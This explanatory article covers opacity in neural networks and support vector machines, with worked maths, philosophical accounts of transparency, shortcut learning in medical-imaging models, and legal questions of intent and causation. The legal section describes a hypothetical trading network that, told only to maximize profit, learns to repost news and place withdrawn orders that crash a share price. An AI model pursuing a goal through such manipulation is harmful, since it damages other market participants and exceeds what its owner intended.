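# The Black Box Problem in Deep Neural Networks and Support Vector Machines

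## How do the two kinds of model turn an input into a decision?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal process they do not understand. In machine learning, the term applies above all to deep neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs). Both can sort images, documents or patients into categories with high accuracy, but neither gives users a usable explanation of why a particular case was put in its category. Anyone who has a trained model can print every number in it and redo its arithmetic by hand, but it is hard to understand what the numbers mean, which depends on how the model uses them.

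Both kinds of model perform classification, which means choosing one label for a case from a fixed set. Each case is described by a list of input variables, which are measured quantities such as the brightness of a pixel, the count of a word in an email or a patient's blood pressure. A picture of 16 by 16 pixels supplies 256 of them. A programmer could write the rule for choosing a label directly for some tasks, but for many nobody knows how. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) gives the usual example of recognizing cats, where the rule would have to capture something that countless cats share across different backgrounds and camera angles. Machine learning replaces the written rule with a formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples whose correct labels people already know.

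With two classes, coded +1 and −1, the formula produces a single number f(x) for an input x, and the sign of f(x) is the decision. The inputs for which f(x) is zero form the decision boundary. To train the model, an engineer chooses a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels, and runs an algorithm that looks for weights with a low total loss. The engineer then tests the model on examples not used in training, because a model can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

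The simplest formula of this kind is a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the d input variables, w₁ to w_d are their weights, and b is a constant offset. The formula can be shortened to w·x + b, where the inner product w·x is the sum of each variable multiplied by its weight. The boundary is a straight line with two input variables, a plane with three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane with more. When there are few variables, a person can interpret the model directly from its weights, since a positive weight means that increasing that variable pushes the decision towards +1. Both families start from this formula but use different methods to produce curved boundaries.

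### The support vector machine

If one straight line separates two groups of points, infinitely many others usually do too. An SVM chooses the line that leaves the widest empty strip, or margin, between the groups. In the notation of Shimodaira's (2026) Edinburgh lecture slides, *Support Vector Machines*, every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ must satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1. (A letter subscript on x marks a whole training example, and a number marks one input variable.) The 1 only fixes the scale of the weights. The margin is then 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the shortest w that meets all the constraints gives the widest margin.

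Real groups overlap, and then no line meets them all. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with this by allowing violations at a price. In the form now standard, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the margin, and it increases linearly as yᵢ f(xᵢ) falls below 1. An example with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and one on the wrong side with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = −1 has a loss of 2. The constant C sets the weight of violations relative to the width of the margin, and engineers usually choose it by trying several values on held-out data.

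The best w is always a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, in which every aᵢ is zero or positive and most are normally zero. The examples with a non-zero aᵢ are the support vectors, which give the method its name. They lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. Deleting any of the other examples and training again would leave the boundary where it was.

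Putting that sum back into the formula for f(x) leaves the training examples present only through inner products, xᵢ·x. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, made use of this. They replaced the inner product with a kernel, a function K that measures the similarity of two inputs in some other way, and obtained the general form of the SVM:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

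In this formula, x is the new input, xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), aᵢ is its weight, learned in training, K(xᵢ, x) is its similarity to the new input, and b is the offset. The sum includes only the support vectors. Each one adds a term that favors its own class, and the term is larger when the support vector has a large weight or closely resembles the new input.

A kernel is not just any measure of similarity. It has to equal an inner product in some feature space, a space whose coordinates are new quantities computed from the input variables. Take K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)² with two input variables. Multiplying out the square shows that it equals the ordinary inner product of two lists of six numbers, where the list for x is

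1, √2x₁, √2x₂, √2x₁x₂, x₁², x₂²

The SVM therefore draws a flat boundary in six dimensions, which can look curved in the original two, and the computer never has to write out the six coordinates. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, at a rate set by σ. Veksler notes in *SVM*, another set of lecture slides, that this kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so the computer could not write out all the coordinates even in principle.

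These spaces get large quickly. Cortes and Vapnik trained SVMs on 7,300 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, each with 256 pixels, using one boundary per digit and polynomial kernels of rising degree. In their results, which Shimodaira reproduces, a linear SVM misclassified 12.0% of the test digits. A degree 2 kernel, with a feature space of about 33,000 dimensions, reduced the error to 4.7%, and a degree 7 kernel, with about 10¹⁶ dimensions, reduced it to 4.3%. The number of support vectors rose much less than the number of dimensions, from 127 at degree 2 to 190 at degree 7.

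Boser and colleagues explain why a boundary with that much freedom can fit the training images without failing on everything else. If we remove one example from a training set that the SVM separates without error, retrain, and test on that example, the SVM can get it wrong only if it was a support vector, because removing any other example leaves the boundary unchanged. So when support vectors are a small share of the examples, the expected error is small too, however many dimensions the feature space has.

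### The layered network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs, and a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes

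h = ReLU(Wx + c), f(x) = u·h + b

where W holds one row of weights for each hidden neuron, c holds their offsets, h is the list of their activations, and u and b are the weights and offset of the output. A deep network has many such layers, each taking the activations of the layer before as its input. The non-linear function is essential. Without it, a weighted sum of weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum, and a hundred layers could do no more than one.

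The network's last step, u·h + b, is a linear classifier like the SVM's, but it acts on the activations h instead of coordinates in a feature space. Cortes and Vapnik themselves described their machine as a two-layer network. In an SVM, whoever picks the kernel fixes the mapping to the feature space before training, and training only places a flat boundary in that space. Training a network also sets W and c, which determine the activations, so nobody specifies what a hidden neuron should respond to.

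Training uses gradient descent, starting from small random weights. For each batch of examples, the computer calculates the loss and its gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers, so one backward pass gives the value for every weight.

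An SVM's training objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Boser and colleagues considered this an important advantage over methods whose solution depends on where they start. Neural networks are trained by such methods, and two runs that start from different random weights generally end with different weights, even when the finished networks perform equally well.

### "Exclusive or" in both models

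"Exclusive or", a logical rule that is true when exactly one of two statements is true, is simple enough to solve by hand and shows how both mechanisms work. With true coded as +1 and false as −1, the target is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they match. No weighted sum b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the same sign as the target in all four cases. The two cases where the inputs differ require b + w₁ − w₂ > 0 and b − w₁ + w₂ > 0, which together imply b > 0, but the two matching cases similarly imply b < 0.

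For the SVM, take the kernel (1 + x·z)² from above and all four cases as training examples. The similarity of each point to itself is (1 + 2)² = 9, and its similarity to each of the other three is 1. The problem is symmetrical, so the four points receive the same weight a, and b is zero. Every point sits exactly on the edge of the margin, where yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. That gives a(9 + 1 − 1 − 1) = 1, so a = 1/8, and all four points are support vectors. (Veksler works the same example and prints a weight of 0.25, but the rows of her own matrix add up to 8, which gives 1/8.) The decision function is

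f(x) = ⅛[(1 + x₁ − x₂)² + (1 − x₁ + x₂)² − (1 + x₁ + x₂)² − (1 − x₁ − x₂)²] = −x₁x₂

Five of the six feature-space coordinates drop out, leaving only the product of the inputs. The boundary is x₁x₂ = 0, which consists of the two axes. *Sheet 8* (Chiarandini, 2013) gives the same answer to a version of this exercise.

For the network, two hidden neurons are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), f(x) = h₁ + h₂ − 1

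The first neuron is active when x₁ is the larger input, and the second when x₂ is. If the inputs are equal, both neurons output zero and only the −1 remains.

| x₁, x₂ | Target | SVM: similarity to (+1,−1), (−1,+1), (+1,+1), (−1,−1) | SVM output | Network: h₁, h₂ | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | +1 | 9, 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 2, 0 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | +1 | 1, 9, 1, 1 | +1 | 0, 2 | +1 |
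| +1, +1 | −1 | 1, 1, 9, 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1 |

The two models give identical outputs at the four corners, but their intermediate columns have nothing in common. The SVM compares each input with four stored examples, while the network stores none. The network's hidden layer gives the same pair of zeros for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so the difference between them is lost before the output. Away from the corners, the outputs can differ too. The network's formula simplifies to |x₁ − x₂| − 1, whose boundary is a pair of parallel diagonal lines, while the SVM's boundary is the two axes. At the point (3, 1), the SVM's output is −3 and the network's is +1, so the models make opposite decisions there even though both classify all four corners correctly.

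A person worked out these network weights by hand, but gradient descent can find such values. Suppose every value is correct except the final offset, which is −0.5 instead of −1. All four outputs are then too high by 0.5. With the average squared error as the loss, the gradient for the offset is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and a step of one tenth of the gradient moves the offset to −0.6. The next step moves it to −0.68, and further steps bring it closer to −1. Other sets of weights also work. For example, doubling the weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it changes three of the numbers without changing any output.

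### History and present use

Neural networks are older than SVMs. According to Cortes and Vapnik, Frank Rosenblatt was working with layered networks by 1962 but could adjust only the output unit's weights, because nobody had a practical way to train the rest. They credit the solution, backpropagation, to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986 and to others at about the same time, although Seppo Linnainmaa had published the modern form of the underlying calculation in 1970. The kernel version of the SVM followed in 1992 and the soft margin in 1995. SVMs competed strongly with neural networks. On the postal digits, the best SVM had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 5.1% for a five-layer network called LeNet1 and 2.5% for people. The balance shifted toward neural networks in 2012, when a deep network trained on graphics processors won the ImageNet image-recognition contest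 by a wide margin.

In 2026, SVMs are still useful when examples are few and the input variables are already meaningful, as in classifying proteins, satellite measurements and text. *Entanglement Classification via Witness Operators generated by Support Vector Machine* (2023) also applies them to quantum states. The main obstacle to using SVMs is the size of the data set. Standard training compares every example with every other, so a million examples require a table of a trillion similarities. Deep networks handle large data sets far better, and they dominate image and speech recognition, translation, medical imaging and text generation.

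Language models, the networks that generate text, are trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nearly all the large ones are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers, which carry information from one token's position to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. Much like the small network above, an MLP layer computes a set of weighted sums, applies a non-linear function to each, and then computes a second set of weighted sums, which it adds to the residual stream. Researchers who refer to a language model's neurons usually mean the units inside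 these MLP layers. After the last layer, one more set of weighted sums gives every possible next token a score, so the decision is a classification like the others, but with tens of thousands of classes or more instead of two.

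## What does it mean to call a model opaque?

A model is opaque when people lack a usable account of how it reaches its outputs. Different causes of opacity call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company or state may keep a model secret to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the model. The people the model affects may lack the training to read code and formulas. Or the model may work in a way that even experts with full access cannot follow. Burrell attributes the experts' difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimization in many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Her examples are a spam filter and a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

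Publishing a model's weights removes only the secrecy, and not all of that, because the training data may remain hidden. If a bank posts its credit model online, an applicant who cannot read formulas still needs someone to interpret it. If the model is a large network, even a statistician gets millions of unlabeled numbers. The usual vocabulary does not separate secrecy from complexity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies "black box" both to functions too complicated for any human to understand and to proprietary ones. In that usage, a three-line scoring rule is a black box as long as a company keeps it secret.

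### Complexity and dimensionality

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, attributes the opacity of deep networks to complexity and that of SVMs to dimensionality, as groundwork for an argument about legal liability. In a deep network, thousands of neurons together produce a decision, and no single neuron holds a distinct part of it. He compares this to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which a beginner can't learn from even a detailed description. An SVM's boundary between two groups is easy to draw when there are two input variables, but nobody can picture it when there are 17 or 1,000. Bathaee concludes that an SVM using dozens or hundreds of variables would be a black box, even though its structure is much simpler than a deep network's.

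But people can understand some things that they cannot picture. A linear SVM with 100 variables has 100 weights, and a doctor can look for the largest ones without imagining a hyperplane. *Explainable AI* (2021), a survey of the field, lists SVMs among the transparent methods, on the grounds that such methods justify their outputs with weights on the input variables. That is true only of linear SVMs, because a kernel SVM attaches its weights to training examples. Yet even for kernel SVMs, the number of dimensions is a poor guide to opacity. The six-dimensional SVM for "exclusive or" reduced to −x₁x₂. With a Gaussian kernel, the SVM would have infinitely many dimensions, but a person could follow its decisions by comparing an input's similarities to the four training examples.

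Bathaee also grades black boxes by how much people can learn from probing them. With a strong black box, nobody can determine how the model reached a decision, which information settled the outcome, or how the variables rank in importance, even by reverse engineering the outputs. A weak black box is also opaque, but people can probe it to rank the variables loosely and predict, to a limited extent, what the model will do. He calls both categories idealizations.

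Few models that people can query freely would count as strong black boxes, since changing one input at a time and recording the effect usually produces some ranking of the inputs by importance. But a ranking can leave out the rule that connects the inputs to the output. In "exclusive or", the output depends on whether the two inputs differ. Flipping either input always flips the output, so the inputs tie for importance, and people can't infer the rule from the tie alone.

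### Lipton's and Creel's tests of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) breaks transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, a model has it if we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

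Even the postal-digit SVMs are too large to be simulatable. Comparing a new 256-pixel image with the roughly 190 support vectors that define each degree 7 boundary takes 190 × 256 = 48,640 multiplications. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 135 hours for one of the ten boundaries.

Decomposability is fragile even in linear models. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who saw only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model with thousands of variables is not simulatable, and one built on heavily engineered variables is not decomposable. A compact network may be easier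 to follow than either.

Later authors have kept Lipton's labels but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), another survey, treats the properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, the two-neuron network for "exclusive or" is a counterexample. It is simulatable, because a person can work through it in a minute, but it is not algorithmically transparent, because gradient descent can reach many different sets of weights for it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that definition covers any deep network with published weights, whereas Lipton used deep learning as his example of a method that lacks algorithmic transparency.

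Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and divides what remains by what an expert would need to know:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models lose it as programmers add patches that make the model run but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, found coding errors only when they compared two standard software packages that should have given the same results.
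- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could find that error by reading the code.

An expert who has the weights and an image can trace every neuron's response in a small network and predict the classification. Creel still considers the network functionally opaque, because the trace does not explain why the classification succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. She similarly objects to simulatability because following one input through a program does not make the whole program transparent. Otherwise, a program would count as transparent if someone could trace just one input that immediately triggers an error message.

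### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. So a model can be opaque to a doctor but not to the engineer who built it, or opaque this year but not next year. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tying opacity so closely to the observer and argues that some opacity in both machine learning and simulations does not arise from anyone's limitations.

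Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that the definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. His criticism concerns simulations but also applies to networks. If the network's whole calculation counts as one element, the network is not opaque, because anyone can know its input and output. If every multiplication counts as an element, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits machine learning better because it requires understanding as well as checking. A second computer can confirm every multiplication in a network without helping anyone understand why the network labeled a picture "cat".

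The table below applies these tests to three models with published weights: a linear SVM with 20 named input variables, a kernel SVM with a few hundred support vectors, and a deep network with millions of weights.

| Test | Linear SVM | Kernel SVM | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with human reasoning | Slight | Large | Large |
| Weak or strong black box | Neither: the weights rank the variables, if all are on a common scale | Weak: probing gives a loose ranking | Weak: probing gives a loose ranking |
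| Simulatability | Yes: 20 multiplications | No: thousands of steps or more | No: millions of steps or more |
| Decomposability | Yes, if each variable has a plain meaning | Partly: each support vector is a real case, but no input variable has its own weight | Not by design: nobody assigns meanings to the hidden neurons |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton's sense) | Yes: training is convex | Yes, once someone has chosen the kernel | No: the result depends on the starting weights |
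| Functional transparency | Yes | Partly: the rule is a weighted vote of similar cases, but the role of each variable is unclear | No |
| Structural transparency | Yes | Yes: the program is short | Partly: experts can trace each step, but a map of the neurons does not explain the result |
| Run transparency | Depends on records of data and hardware | Same | Same |
| Epistemic opacity | Not opaque to someone who knows the formula | Opaque if every similarity calculation is relevant | Essentially opaque to humans if every multiplication is relevant |

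A kernel SVM is similar to a deep network in how hard it is to explain why it made a decision, but similar to a linear SVM in how hard it is to explain how training produced the model.

### Which property of a network makes it opaque?

Søgaard (2023), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, builds his account on that same division. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Other writers have blamed opacity on five common properties of deep networks:

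- size, the number of parameters
- continuity, computing with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols
- non-linearity
- instrumentality, relying on internal parameters that have no defined meaning
- incrementality, learning from small batches of data in an order that affects the result

Søgaard tests whether each of these properties is sufficient by itself to make a model opaque by adding only that property to a plainly transparent model. He starts from a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-else rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate evidence from each input variable.

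Only size makes these models inference-opaque. A reader can grasp that four positive words outweigh two negative ones in a 50-word film review. As reviews get longer, the relevant words become too many to hold in short-term memory, and nobody could follow a tree with a million nested conditions. The other properties do not make inference opaque. Naive Bayes already computes with continuous probabilities. Decision trees are already non-linear, as are income taxes whose rate changes at a threshold. Internal quantities can be understood even without a direct counterpart in the input, just as physicists use mass as shorthand for volume times density. Incremental training doesn't matter either, because random initialization could by chance produce exactly the weights that training would have produced, and the two identical networks would be equally hard to read.

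Training-opacity depends on how a model is trained, not on its size. A Naive Bayes classifier of any size is not training-opaque, because each of its parameters is a simple statistic of the training data. But even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because their final values can depend on the order in which thousands or millions of examples arrived. Søgaard makes an exception for incremental methods that are guaranteed to reach the same result in any order.

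He concludes that making a network linear, or rounding its values to discrete ones, will not make it transparent if it remains large. Researchers can sometimes prune 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. He also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

A rule with only two fixed numbers is a difficult case for that hypothesis. The rule takes an input x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 3.9x(1 − x), repeats this 50 times, and outputs +1 if the result is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. A change in the ninth decimal place of x can reverse the output, and an expert can say little about why a given x produces +1 without doing all 50 steps. Søgaard could reply that 50 steps are a form of size, as he does for long chains of ReLUs, but then size has to include the length of the computation as well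 as the number of parameters. Length also matters here only because each step is non-linear, since 50 linear steps could be combined into one. The models in Søgaard's test remain understandable when he adds non-linearity because they are small and short, but non-linearity can make long models opaque.

He anticipates the general objection that the properties cause opacity in combination. He replies that many networks lack one of the five, and that other methods are large, instrumental and incremental but are not known for being opaque. One example is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees updated as data arrive. This reply does not address the combination of non-linearity and length, which deep networks have by design.

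Whether training has a single solution seems to matter more for opacity than whether it is incremental. If a neural network is trained with each gradient computed from the whole training set, there are no batches and no data order, yet the final weights still depend on the random starting point and are no easier to explain. An SVM trained in small batches, with suitable step sizes, approaches the same boundary in any order because its objective is convex. But even a single solution is not a full explanation, because the weights of an SVM's support vectors all depend on one another, and a person cannot easily trace one of them back to the data.

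### Objections to the term

Some people who accept these difficulties still reject the phrase "black box". In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, an independent blogger's account of a university event, Henry (2026) describes a quiz whose answer was that AIs are black boxes because nobody fully understands them. Henry agrees that nobody does, but argues that the answer confuses not understanding a model with not being able to look inside it. People who can only send text to a language model and read its replies can't look inside, but those who hold its weights can read its internal state layer by layer, even though they haven't finished working out what they see. He compares this to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which he would not call a black box even though biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

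The distinction is useful because disclosure can give people access to a model, but understanding it takes research. The worm is a less comforting example than Henry intends. Researchers have had a full map of its 302 neurons for four decades and still have not settled how they work, so full access to a network with millions of neurons does not ensure that people will understand it soon. Calling a model "not yet understood" also presupposes that people will eventually understand it, and Humphreys's category of essential opacity covers cases in which they cannot.

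Another objection is that human judgment is opaque too. Lipton notes that people have none of his three kinds of transparency, and a Crooked Timber blog post (2026) adds that human minds are often opaque to themselves as well as to each other. Søgaard argues that deep networks are less opaque than people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose past patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, neither of them can tell whether the eyebrows influenced her, because introspection is unreliable and nobody has a record of her reasoning. An engineer can print every step of a network's computation and, with enough storage, keep its whole training history. A hospital could rerun the network on the same photograph with the eyebrows altered, which nobody can do with Mary's original diagnosis.

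This comparison shows that opacity alone is a weak reason to prefer a person to a model, but it leaves out what people can do about a bad decision. Bathaee notes that lawyers can cross-examine a person and read their e-mails. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that people can question a flawed human judgment, appeal it and eventually overturn it, whereas an algorithm can make millions of decisions a day, too many for the usual appeal procedures to handle. Mary's bias affects only the patients she sees, but a network with the same bias would repeat it in every hospital that used it.

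## What goes wrong when nobody can say why a model decided?

In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee using camera images. On each trip he drove for a few minutes while the network learned to copy him, then let it steer. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that this went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He found the cause only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. It had been using the roadside grass to judge the direction of the road, which did not work at the bridge. Driving on ordinary roads would not have exposed the fault, because steering by the grass there produces the same commands as steering by the road.

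Researchers call a cue like the grass a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training data but has no dependable connection to what the model is supposed to detect.

### Chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in one hospital also works in another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

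A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The higher figure overstated its performance even within the training hospitals, where it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other images came from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that a model that ranked patients only by hospital would score 0.861.

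A network trained to recognize which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which color the regions that contribute most to an output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to notice that the emergency department's scanners stored pictures with inverted colors.

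To test whether networks would exploit such differences, they assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
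| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every uneven split raised the score at the training hospitals. The Indiana scores are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but every uneven split lowered them.

COVID-19 produced a more extreme version of the problem. Many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the groups had generally published instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks, so the team built hundreds of variants. Following the published approach, they took 408 positive images from an online collection, drawn from scientific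 papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, separated the positive cases from the negative ones. They also assembled a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, whose positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

Networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks scored 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. A news article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' own department at the University of Washington, said their accuracy fell by half. More precisely, the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

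The team used several methods to find the cause. Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also the markers and the image borders. The team edited other images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative patient. The negative patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive patient's odds fell by a factor of nearly 300, although the estimate remained near 99%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

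A smaller network lost just as much accuracy on outside images, and so did a linear classifier applied to the outputs of a fixed network. So the shortcuts came from how people had collected the data, and opacity made them hard to notice. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was likely "rare or nonexistent", though several hospitals had installed at least one of them for unknown purposes.

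### What testing can and cannot catch

In each of these cases, the model relied on the wrong cue, did well on tests that resembled its training data, and did worse when conditions changed. An image classifier that recognized horses by a tag on the photographs failed in the same way. A model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk would have failed similarly if doctors had relied on it. Testing on new examples from the same source can't reveal such a fault, because the shortcut works there too.

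Testing a model at other hospitals is a much better check, and some recent systems pass. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six studies published since 2022. In a 2025 study, a commercial system for finding prostate cancer in MRI scans had an AUC of 0.95 on internal data and 0.91 on external data, and it still found 95% of significant cancers. In another, a network for finding multiple sclerosis lesions fell from 0.95 on internal data to 0.836 on external data, but only to 0.933 when its developers added computer-generated images to the training data.

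A good result at a new hospital does not prove that a model uses the right evidence, because some shortcuts work in every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility, that a network could learn to look for chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. Such a network could score well at many hospitals but miss untreated emergency patients.

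External tests can therefore reveal that something is wrong, but they rarely show what, and they miss any condition that the testers did not think to vary. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanation methods before they use a model. Their own study supports combining methods, since the heatmaps suggested what to look for but only the edited images showed that the markers changed the output.

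Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate positive from negative images better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method finds only shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for.

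### Intent and causation in court

When a model causes harm, a court may need to know what led to the model's decision. Bathaee argues that intent and causation, two of the most common requirements in American law, no longer work if nobody can explain that decision.

His main example of the problem with intent is a network that trades shares. Its owner tells it only to maximize profit and gives it access to a Twitter account. It learns to repost news stories around the time of its trades and to place orders that it quickly withdraws. A share price then crashes and the network profits. If a person had planned this, it could be market manipulation, but the owner never intended it and can't say what part the reposts played. The trained network contains no instruction to manipulate the price, whereas the instructions in an ordinary program can provide evidence of intent. In *United States v.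 Coscia*, a trader was convicted of placing orders he meant to cancel after his programmer testified that he had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

Other laws depend on the reasons for a decision, or require proof of intent before a claim can go forward. In Bathaee's example, a judge relies on a network trained on past criminal sentences, and the network has learned to use zip codes in a way that reproduces racial bias. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a defendant who challenges this as unconstitutional must show discriminatory intent, not just unequal results. The defendant cannot show this, because the judge did not intend to discriminate and a network cannot have intent.

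Opaque models complicate legal tests of causation. Negligence law generally limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. That limit is hard to apply when even a model's developer can't predict its behavior. Fraud law often requires victims to show that they relied on a false statement. If an investment fund's neural network buys shares in a company that lied about its research, the fund may be unable to show that the lie affected the network's decision.

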